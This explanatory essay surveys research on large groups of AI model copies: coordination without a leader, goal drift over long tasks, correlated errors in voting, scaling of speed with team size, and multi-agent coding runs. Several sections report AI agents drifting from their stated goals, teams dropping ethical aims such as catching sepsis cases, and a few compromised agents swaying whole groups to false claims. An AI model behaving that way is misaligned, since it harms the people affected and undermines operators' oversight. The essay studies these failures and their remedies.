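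The other task was a maze of 391 rooms with 27 dead ends, one of which was the exit. Each copy explored its own version of the same maze, and the team succeeded when any copy found the exit. Every copy saw the doors of a room listed in the same order. Copies that couldn't talk tended to take the first door, so they followed the same paths. These teams succeeded less often when the exit lay behind the second door of the first junction, and much less often when it lay behind the third. Copies that could talk claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished. Their success barely depended on where the exit was, and their routes overlapped about half as much.

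Teams of four that could exchange messages found the exit 89.6% of the time, compared with 70.3% for teams trained the same way but without messages. That gap exaggerates the value of communication, because the silent teams started from a model that had learned from examples of copies exchanging messages and then could not send any. Copies trained alone are a fairer comparison, and the best of four such copies found the exit 80.2% of the time. After Jha and colleagues corrected for making several comparisons, the remaining lead of about nine points was not significant, but a seven-point lead with six copies was. With eight or more copies there was no lead, because that many independent explorers nearly always find the exit.

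An operator could also get some of this benefit without any messages. If each copy saw the doors in a different order, the copies would spread out. Jha and colleagues deliberately ruled this out because the team would then have taken varied routes without having to coordinate. In practice an operator would want that variety, and telling each copy which branch to start with takes only one line of instructions.

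Training on the maze itself added little to what both kinds of copy had already learned from scripted examples. The examples alone brought the talking teams to 84.9% and best-of-four to 81.8%. Without them, both stayed at or below about 15% after maze training, and teams did no better than independent copies. Rewarding each copy only for its own success worked as well here as the shared reward, since a report that a branch is empty helps its reader find the exit. When exploring alone, a copy from a trained team did about eight points worse than a copy trained to work alone.

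Jha and colleagues trained each condition only once and tested it with six random seeds. The seeds show how much the test results vary by chance, but not how much they might have changed if training had been repeated.

### Which tasks suit local autonomy

Copies do well on their own when each can attempt the whole task, or a separable part of it, and can check a result without asking anyone. Financial research, puzzle games and packing are examples. In such tasks a lost message only slows the team down, because the copy that missed it still has its own attempt.

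Teams can do well even on tasks whose steps must be done in sequence. The levels of an ARC game come one after another, as do the steps of crafting a wall, yet teams did better the further they got into a game. Each level takes long exploration, and a copy that passes it can tell the others how. Crafting a wall takes only three short steps, and once a team has divided them there is nothing left to save. Long tasks with clear stages may therefore suit teams, provided each copy has enough budget to make real progress between messages.

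Autonomy does worst when a correct answer requires every copy's facts. In the SILO-BENCH tasks, copies with good partial information still gave useless final answers. A single agent that reads everything does much better on these tasks, as long as everything fits in its context. When it doesn't fit, a central agent or a tree of agents has to combine the parts, and the models in these tests did that badly.

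Much strategic work combines tasks that copies can do separately with decisions that depend on all of their results. A company entering a new market can send copies to study different cities, but its budget depends on all of their reports. It also rarely has a measure, like the score in a packing problem, that quickly shows whether its plan is improving. The Terminal-Bench result suggests that copies may gain less from sharing under those conditions, but the test was too small to be strong evidence.

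Training can greatly improve pooling, at least in small groups. A 0.6-billion-parameter model went from almost never succeeding to succeeding nine times in ten, so the heavy losses of the much larger untrained models in SILO-BENCH probably reflect behavior that training could correct more than a fixed limit. Training had less room to improve search, where independent copies already do well. None of these studies trained copies to divide up a chain of dependent steps, so it is unknown whether training could undo the 39% to 70% losses on planning.

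## Experiments on whether copies stay consistent

Copies of one model can share facts, goals and mistakes. From the start, they share the general knowledge in their weights, but not what each one learns on the job. An operator can write the same goal into every copy's instructions, but each copy reads it alongside different documents and messages. Mistakes that come from the weights affect every copy from the start, and messages between copies do little to expose them.

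The many-copies reply works only if the copies agree on facts and decisions wherever their tasks overlap, and keep the same goal for as long as the strategy lasts. The reply would be stronger if the copies made different mistakes, because then they could correct each other.

### Agreement without a leader

Sometimes it doesn't matter what a group chooses as long as everyone chooses the same thing, such as a format for reports. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether agents could settle such a choice without a leader.

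The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Each group of agents ran on a single model, so its members were copies. Half of each group started with one of two meaningless options and half with the other. A program then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current options, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and their instructions didn't mention agreement. The researchers also swapped the options' labels at random, because most models were slightly more likely to choose one letter than another.

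In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed unanimously in all 20 runs, while those on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, one formula described the agents' choices well:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

Here P is the probability that an agent picks the first option, and m is that option's lead as a fraction of the group. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the "majority force" because it measures how strongly an agent tends to follow the majority.

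Suppose 60 of 100 agents favour the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent picks that option about 60% of the time, so the split stays about the same. If β is 3, it picks that option 77% of the time, so the majority grows. A group therefore moves towards agreement only if β is above 1.

Unanimity requires a higher β. When a group has nearly agreed, each agent still picks the unpopular option with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. This comes to one dissenter when β = ½ ln N, the threshold De Marzo and colleagues use for reliable coordination. That threshold is about 1.7 for a group of 30, 2.2 for 80, and 3.5 for 1,000.

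For most models, β fell as the group grew. The estimated limit on group size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group in the study. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test usually had higher limits. When the researchers let 150 Llama agents split wherever they disagreed, the group divided over several rounds until the subgroups were small enough to stay together.

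These limits are less restrictive than they look, because they mark the point where unanimity becomes unlikely. With a β of 2, a group of 1,000 would practically never be unanimous, but about 98% of its members would stay on the same side, which would be good enough for most joint work. The failure is serious when β drops below 1, as it did for some models in larger groups, because then no majority lasts.

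It isn't clear why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the fall to agents' difficulty reading long lists. Agents follow a three-to-one majority perfectly at any group size, but they have trouble detecting a slight majority in a long list. If so, a program that counted the list and reported the totals might raise the limit. However, De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks, and they connect the fall to the social setting that the instructions describe.

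The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the task was far simpler than strategic work. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that the task had no correct answer, no reward and no unequal information. Giordano De Marzo told her that the results show only that "a basic ingredient is in place". The agents also had a complete and current list of everyone's choices, which situated agents usually lack. If 1,000 agents chose ten times each, they would read about ten million entries to settle one arbitrary question. An operator could have settled it with one line in their instructions.

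Later studies have changed the task, and their results differ. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents had conflicting preferences, and most open models could not reach consensus unless every agent could communicate with the whole group. With most of these models, agents formed smaller agreeing groups when they could talk only to neighbours than when they could not talk at all.

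By contrast, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all groups settled on one word although no agent ever saw the whole group. Agents met in pairs, and each chose one of two words and scored points if the words matched. Each agent remembered its last few encounters. To make very large groups practical, the researchers recorded how four models responded to every possible memory and then ran simulations from those records. The only groups that failed to agree were some large Llama groups and a few small Qwen groups. Memory and a reward for matching therefore seem to remove much of the size limit, at least when there are only two options.

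### Agreement on the wrong thing

Groups often settled on a different word than a single copy would have chosen. One copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single copies of all four models had nearly the same slight preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen or Phi copies settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama copies settled on "his". Beyond a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, a group chose the same word every time. Flint and colleagues can predict these outcomes from the models' recorded responses, so large groups may be quite predictable, but only to somebody who simulates the whole group.

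Following the majority does more damage when one answer is true and the other false. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes simulations of up to 10,000 agents in which groups running on four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims. How well the agents were connected did not explain which groups did so. In a follow-up study by De Marzo's team, agents could also agree completely on a wrong decision, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

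A few agents that never change their position can also change a group's choice. Researchers measure this by adding agents that always promote one option, however many others disagree. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports earlier results in which the share needed to change the whole group's choice was about 25% for people, but from 2% to 67% for AI agents, depending on the model. With the most easily swayed model, 20 copies out of 1,000 could be enough. An intruder might control those 20, or their goals might have changed.

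### Goals over a long task

A copy usually receives its goal as text at the start of its context, and everything that happens afterwards adds more text. Researchers call a shift in the copy's behaviour away from that goal "goal drift". An experiment on drift is relevant to the reply because copies that drift in different directions no longer share a strategy.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stock-trading simulation that Arike and colleagues had built a year earlier. An agent manages a fund with one stated goal, such as maximising profit, while news and messages from stakeholders push it towards another, such as cutting emissions. The agent's drift score is 0 when all the fund's money is in stocks that serve the stated goal and 1 when none of it is.

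Arike and colleagues had found drift in several earlier models. In the new tests, GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, but newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift. This is good evidence for the reply, since the newer models kept to their goal under deliberate pressure.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its whole record in their context. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash now drifted too, although neither had when starting afresh. Versions that reason at length before answering held up better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. For most models, results varied considerably between runs that began with the same inherited record. Menon and colleagues conclude that small changes in context can decide whether a model resists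 drift. Two copies with the same weights and history could therefore end up pursuing different goals because of the messages they received afterwards.

In another test, each model spent 15 steps maximising profit, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it reasoned at length, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. If an operator changes strategy partway through, copies with long histories may therefore keep working towards the old goal while new copies work towards the new one.

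Some of the measured drift was more like poor execution than a change of goal. In one version, models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. The researchers ran each condition only ten times. In a second simulation, set in an emergency room, the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting. Copies would also usually pass on a short note rather than a full record, and a note may influence the next copy less.

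*Drift No More?* (2025) describes long conversations in which drift levelled off instead of growing without limit, and in which reminding the model of its goal lowered the level. Suppose a copy picks up one point of drift on every turn and corrects a tenth of its existing drift. Its drift settles at ten points, or at five if reminders lead it to correct a fifth. An operator can send such reminders to thousands of copies very cheaply, without knowing what each one is doing.

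### Teams that behave worse than their members

Copies can also stop serving a goal because of how their work is divided. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team running on the same model. Both did the same twelve jobs, ten business proposals and two pieces of software, each of which set a commercial aim against an ethical one. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better commercially but followed the ethical principles that Anthropic publishes for its models less closely.

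Part of the reason was that agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole proposal, whereas a single agent always considered them. Some agents raised concerns by email, but others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. About a fifth of the gap arose because single agents more often refused to write a proposal at all, but most of it remained when the researchers compared only finished proposals.

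In the sepsis task from that study, agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for a deadly infection. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used the task to find out why teams behave differently. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because that budget lets the program treat only 14 of the 100 test patients, and 28 have sepsis. The share of cases the program catches therefore shows which aim the agents put first.

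Each team had a manager, who split the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, who did one part each and could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a program written by one copy working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In the study's other software task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, about three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't judge how a team will behave by testing one copy, or by testing a team on a different task.

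Srinivasan and colleagues examined what the agents had done in each sepsis run. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on patient data, to notice the missed cases, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. This explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

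The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole system before splitting the work, and to give one programmer the job of making the finished system safe, with permission to change any file. Together, these measures brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents for every model. Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

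These gaps don't seem inevitable. Shen and colleagues found that with Claude Opus 4.5 the gap almost disappeared on the business proposals and the sepsis task but stayed the same size on the news recommender. They found no clear gap for the GPT models. Both studies used tasks designed to create a conflict, and most of their evidence comes from one company's models.

Even so, these results weaken the claim that copies with the same weights will roughly share aims. The agents in the sepsis team all had the same weights and knew what the system was for. The aim was lost because it belonged to the whole system while each agent worked on a part. The same could happen to any aim that no agent's part includes, such as staying within a total budget or keeping a plan secret. The remedy also brings back a small centre, made up of a document that every agent reads and one agent that looks at the whole.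 That agent needs far less information than a central planner, but with 1,000 parts instead of eight it could not inspect them all itself.

### Shared mistakes

If copies make different mistakes, they can remove most of them by voting. Suppose each of five voters is wrong 10% of the time, independently. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

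If all five copies are always wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and four of the votes add nothing. Real voters fall between this extreme and full independence. Suppose all five copies get the same 5% of questions wrong, and on the rest each copy errs independently, just often enough to be wrong 10% of the time overall.

| Voters | Independent mistakes | Half the mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
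|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 1,001 | practically 0 | 5.0% | 10% |

In the middle column, nearly all the benefit comes from the first few voters, and no number of copies brings the error below 5%.

The best evidence on real models mostly compares different models, not copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did two accurate models. Copies have even more in common, so their mistakes probably overlap more.

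Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what this does to voting. If k voters' mistakes have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent voters. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent voters, and even an unlimited number like them would be worth only 2.6. Together they were right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual records would have reached about 94%.

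Much weaker correlations still matter in large groups. *Odds Law* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent voters. But this equivalent number measures how much the vote fluctuates, and it doesn't always limit accuracy. If the shared influences never lead most voters to the wrong answer, a larger committee still approaches the right answer, only more slowly.

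Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is right. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but voting could not identify which one.

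*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested models that vote on people's behalf, running each model five times per voter. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Taking the majority vote of the five runs did not measurably change the errors for the group of voters whom the models represented worst.

Copies have more room to differ in mathematics. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had eight copies of an open OpenAI model vote on the answers to 50 difficult problems. Over 21 attempts at the whole set, they solved an average of 39.3 problems, and the best result in any version of the experiment was 42. The competition's organisers separately estimated that the same model would solve about 45 or 46 of the problems at least once if it tried each one 20 times. Although 20 tries find more right answers than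 eight, the gap suggests that copies often find a right answer that most of them would reject, so a way of checking answers would help more than extra votes. Giving the copies different problem-solving strategies didn't help, because every alternative strategy was weaker on average than the original.

### How much the same weights help

Repeated runs of Claude give nearly identical votes, which makes them useless as a check. The same similarity would help copies that have to coordinate without messages, because each could predict the others' choices from its own. Training or instructing one model to pursue a goal also applies to all its copies at once. With a thousand different models, an operator would have to do this separately for each, and would have less idea how they would respond to one another.

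This predictability weakens as the copies' contexts diverge, and even a small difference may be enough. In the trading simulation, some models with the same history acted differently when they received different messages, and in the sepsis task, giving copies a narrower job changed what they looked after. After copies have worked apart for a week, one copy's behavior may therefore be a poor guide to another's. Reminders and shared documents can reduce the problem, but somebody has to keep them up to date.

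An operator could mix different models so that their mistakes differ, but this gives up much of the predictability and may gain little. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

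Sending copies to look at different things is more promising. If ten copies try to recall whether a supplier is reliable, they will probably share any mistake in what the model learned. If each copy instead visits a different customer of the supplier, their reports can be wrong for separate reasons. Shared mistakes should therefore do least harm when copies report on their own surroundings, which is their role in the reply, and most harm when they judge a whole plan. A thousand copies that would all have written the same plan are unlikely to find what is wrong with it.

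## How much each added copy contributes

The hundredth copy on a job helps less than the second did, partly because copies make the same mistakes, repeat each other's work, wait for each other and spend time on messages. If these losses grew fast enough, a group of thousands would do worse than a group of ten, and the many-copies reply would fail at the scale it is about. In most measurements, added copies usually keep helping, but each one helps less than the one before.

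A group of copies can reach a better result than one copy could, or reach the same result sooner. The two are easy to confuse because most tests stop after a fixed time.

### From one agent to a hundred

BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for obscure facts, gives a rough idea of what a team adds to a strong model. Anthropic published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and corrected them after finding that some answers had come from leaked solutions. R&D World (2026) compiled the company's figures for two later models. The last column shows how many of the single agent's failures the team avoided.

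| Model | One agent | Team | Failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

The later models gained more from working in teams, although they had less room to improve. That could mean they cooperate better. But a team usually uses more tokens than one agent, and best-of-N might have produced part of the gain.

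Anthropic tested larger groups with Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, going from one agent to ten improved results much more than adding agents beyond ten. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

A simple search can produce the same pattern. Suppose each copy, working alone, has a 0.5% chance of finding an answer each hour. After two hours, the chance that at least one copy has found it is 63% with 100 copies and 10% with ten. The ten copies also reach 63% after twenty hours, when they too have spent 200 agent-hours. The 100 copies would therefore have a large advantage in a two-hour test but none in a test that gave both groups 200 agent-hours. If the model can't find the answer at all, the chance stays at zero however many copies run and for however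 long.

### Eight web developers

The parts of a program have to fit together, so software development should show coordination overhead more clearly than a search does. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of 1 to 32 agents build eight small web applications, including an online shop and a library system. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The instructions and the set of roles, such as architect and engineer, stayed the same while the number of agents changed.

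The researchers measured the tokens used per agent,

T_p(n) = T_t(n) / n,

where T_t(n) is the total that n agents used. Tokens per agent fell until the group had about eight members (six for a ticket-booking application) and then rose again. The total rose all the way.

Using the fewest tokens per agent therefore doesn't make eight the best team size. Suppose one agent uses 100,000 tokens on an application, eight agents use 20,000 each, and sixteen use 25,000 each. The group of eight has the lowest average, but it uses 160,000 tokens in total, compared with 100,000 for the single agent. The group of sixteen uses 400,000. Wu and colleagues did not compare the quality of the applications or the finishing times across group sizes, so the larger groups may have produced better applications or finished sooner.

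Average token use per agent rose beyond about eight agents. An average can rise only if the newest member adds more than the average to the total, so each newcomer added more tokens than the average member had been using, either through its own work or by giving the others more to read.

The study's title refers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book in which the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks suggested organising programmers like a surgical team, with a few specialists supporting one person who does the critical work. In Wu and colleagues' version, a coordinator splits up the job, gives the parts to specialists, passes results between them and assembles the application. Specialists contact one another directly only when their parts depend on each other. A group of 32 agents has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 possible pairs,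 but a coordinator needs only 31 links to reach all the others.

A test on five applications compared this arrangement with MetaGPT, which gives several agents the roles found in a software company, and with a single agent, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The test used a different Moonshot model throughout.

| Arrangement | Required functions completed | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
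| Coordinator and specialists | 84% | 7,637 | 136 seconds |
| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 24 seconds |
| Coordinator and specialists (second comparison) | 85.7% | 7,437 | 215 seconds |
| Claude Code | 82.0% | 7,280 | 160 seconds |

The team used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, so its better structure may not fully explain its large lead. It used about as many tokens as Claude Code and completed slightly more functions, but a gap of 3.7 points over five applications is weak evidence. The team also took a third longer than Claude Code, mostly because of a single inventory application, which took the team 463 seconds and Claude Code 225.

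Structured coordination therefore kept quality up without making the team faster than one agent. The applications were probably too small to show a benefit, since one agent could write each in a few minutes. Wu and colleagues didn't repeat the test of 1 to 32 agents with a coordinator, so we don't know whether a coordinator would move the turning point beyond eight agents.

### How speed grows with numbers

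Economists who study research use a parameter λ, called "stepping on toes", to measure how much people get in each other's way. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has applied it to AI agents in a post that Understanding AI quotes. If N agents together work N^λ times as fast as one, then λ = 1 means the task splits perfectly and λ = 0 means extra agents don't help. In practice, λ is usually between 0 and 1.

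λ also determines how much extra compute the copies use. N agents take 1/N^λ of the time one agent would need, so together they use N × 1/N^λ = N^(1−λ) times as much compute for the same result.

Ord estimates that groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol have a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, close to economists' estimates for teams of people. Each cell of the table gives the figure for λ = 0.5 first, then the figure for λ = 0.7.

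| Agents | Times faster than one agent | Times more compute per result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 to 5 | 3.2 to 2 |
| 100 | 10 to 25 | 10 to 4 |
| 1,000 | 32 to 126 | 32 to 8 |
| 10,000 | 100 to 630 | 100 to 16 |

The newest copy in a group of N adds about λN^(λ−1) times the speed of a lone copy. That is between 16% and 35% in a group of ten, and between 0.5% and 4.4% in a group of 10,000. A company would pay for the ten-thousandth copy only if it were in a great hurry or if copies were very cheap.

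If Opus 5.5 had a λ in the same range, ten copies would need 6 to 10 hours to match what 100 copies do in two. This is consistent with Anthropic's test, in which the smaller groups caught up, although Ord's estimate is for another company's model.

A single exponent is unlikely to hold at every size. If 1% of a task must run in sequence, no number of copies can speed it up more than a hundredfold, and a speed-up of 630 is possible only if the sequential part is below about 0.16%. Decisions that have to wait for every copy's results are sequential, so a task with many of them would stop getting faster long before it had 10,000 copies working on it.

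λ also depends on the task and on training. The thousand copies that each maintain software for a different customer have a λ of practically 1, because they never step on one another's toes. And OpenAI has been training its models for joint work. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning there, has explained that earlier reasoning models learned to think alone, and that messages from other agents broke their concentration. The company now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages and encouragement to reach goals together. If this works, λ should rise. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a similar point about research in general. Forecasters usually ask how fast the supply of research effort will grow, but they also need to know how fast technology improves our ability to use a lot of effort at once.

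### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problem is to determine whether the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have smooth solutions, or whether a smooth flow can break down. Around 10,000 agents worked on it simultaneously for 88 hours, using an unreleased model.

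Ramez Naam, a futurist, describes the problem as solved. The Clay Institute can't award its prize for a September 2026 proof before late 2028, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Until mathematicians have accepted the proof, it is best to treat the result as OpenAI's claim.

The run took 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of computing for one copy. If Ord's range applied, a lone copy would have needed only between one year and a little over six for the same work, because much of the group's effort would have gone into overlap and coordination. A group of 1,000 would have needed between 12 and 18 days instead of under four, and used between a third and a half of the compute. These figures are only an illustration, since Ord's estimate is for a different model and probably a different kind of work.

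Brown's account fits this. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried the smaller group because such runs are expensive. He gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." His opinion deserves some weight because multi-agent work is his field and he had little reason to play it down, but OpenAI would have to run the comparison to test his view.

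It is also unclear what dividing the credit means here. Understanding AI suggests Brown may have meant that one copy would eventually have found the proof. In that case, the model made the result possible and the group brought it forward by a year or more. Ten thousand copies of a much weaker model might never have found it. For the many-copies reply, this suggests that adding copies multiplies what a model can already do but does much less to make up for what it can't.

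### Whether copies add more than speed

Naam makes that the centre of his argument, in a post on the economics blog Noahpinion. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, and argues that they do much less to make hard problems solvable. He arranges the possible returns from adding agents as a ladder:

- super-linear, where twice the agents produce more than twice the output;
- linear, where output doubles with the number of agents, as it does with independent jobs;
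- a power law with an exponent below 1, where doubling the output takes 4 times the agents at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times at 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1;
- logarithmic, where every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount;
- sub-logarithmic, where each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the gains may stop altogether.

Based on Ord's λ, speed is on the third rung. According to Naam, the clearest evidence on larger teams puts intelligence, by which he means success on harder problems, on the fourth or fifth rung.

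Naam disputes the idea that millions of AI researchers running in parallel would improve AI at an explosive rate. In an illustrative model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. If λ, the exponent on the number of agents, is between 0.5 and 0.7, doubling the number of agents makes work go only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Naam also points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship follows a power law, its exponent is about 0.1.

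The last figure is weaker evidence against swarms than it looks. AI research experiments need computing power, so a chip shortage could limit how many are run, however many agents there are to design them. Tokens per researcher also doesn't measure how many copies are working on one problem.

Many of the team measurements are also hard to interpret because they are scores capped at 100%, which have to flatten near the top. Moving from 90% to 95% looks like a smaller gain than moving from 50% to 60%, but it removes half of the remaining failures instead of a fifth. A flattening curve therefore does not by itself show that extra agents have stopped helping with the hardest problems.

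Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, also wasn't sure, when he introduced the post, how much the limits on swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily. An operator who can run 1,000 copies of this year's model can usually run a good number of copies of next year's.

Even if Naam is right that copies mostly add speed, speed can determine what is achievable. Suppose a company has three days to submit a bid that one copy would need 30 days to prepare. With a λ of 0.5, 100 copies can finish it in time, and with a λ of 0.7, 27 are enough. Strategy involves many such deadlines, because opponents act and markets change in the meantime. Speed also helps with the situated critique, because a plan that takes an hour to prepare has less time to go out of date than one that takes a week.

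In AI research, speed can turn into capability more directly. Agents that run experiments on how to improve a model make the next model more capable, though not themselves. Brown doubts that this will make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, though he didn't rule out a factor of three. Some of the experiments take time to finish. So far the effect seems modest. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI.

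The more direct objection to Naam is that some teams have solved tasks that lone agents didn't, as Park and colleagues' teams of five did in one of the ARC games. Understanding AI treats as open whether this holds beyond a few examples. It may hold for long tasks, because a lone copy has to get through every stage itself. If it has a small chance of failing permanently at each stage, more time may not be enough for it to finish.

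### Tasks with checkable answers

Nearly all the evidence that large groups help comes from work with checkable answers. A fact found on the web either answers the question or doesn't, and other agents can check a proof line by line. *Understanding AI* suggests that AI research is similar enough, because its tasks are long and its progress is measurable, for research agents to have a higher λ than Ord's estimate.

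An experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. As MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes it, they gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days, graphics processors and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made hardly any progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

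Kirgis and colleagues attributed the failures partly to the agents' uncreative responses to flawed research designs and partly to their difficulty abandoning unpromising approaches. The agents also misjudged what a publishable paper requires. Two papers are a small sample, and the experiment did not vary the number of agents. But another thousand copies probably would not have fixed the agents' misjudgment of what is publishable, because the same model would have had to pick out the good paper from any extra ones they wrote.

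## What large groups of agents have done in practice

Software companies have run groups of hundreds of agents for days on a single project. These runs weren't controlled experiments, but they lasted long enough to reveal problems that a short test would miss. Developers and outside investigators have described who made the decisions, how the agents found out what the others were doing, what broke and what fixed it.

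### Equals sharing a list of tasks

Cursor, a company that sells AI tools to programmers, had agents build a web browser from scratch in early 2026. A browser is hard to divide into separate tasks because its many parts must work together. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin recalls starting with one agent, which lost track of its work and kept declaring success far too early. He later tried a group of agents with equal roles and one shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so two agents couldn't claim the same task.

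Twenty agents working this way got about as much done as one to three. Some held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, while the others waited. Suppose each agent works for four minutes between visits to the file and then holds the lock for two. Three agents are then enough to keep the lock in constant use, and the other seventeen add nothing. The robots queueing at a door had the same problem.

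Lin's team then removed the lock and made an edit fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes that were unlikely to conflict with other agents' work. No agent took responsibility for a whole feature, and the group worked for long periods without progress.

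Agents with equal status did better at Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. A copy claimed a task by creating a text file in a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, Git, which tracked changes to the code, made the second choose another. Each file locked only one task, so the copies didn't queue for a single file as Cursor's agents had.

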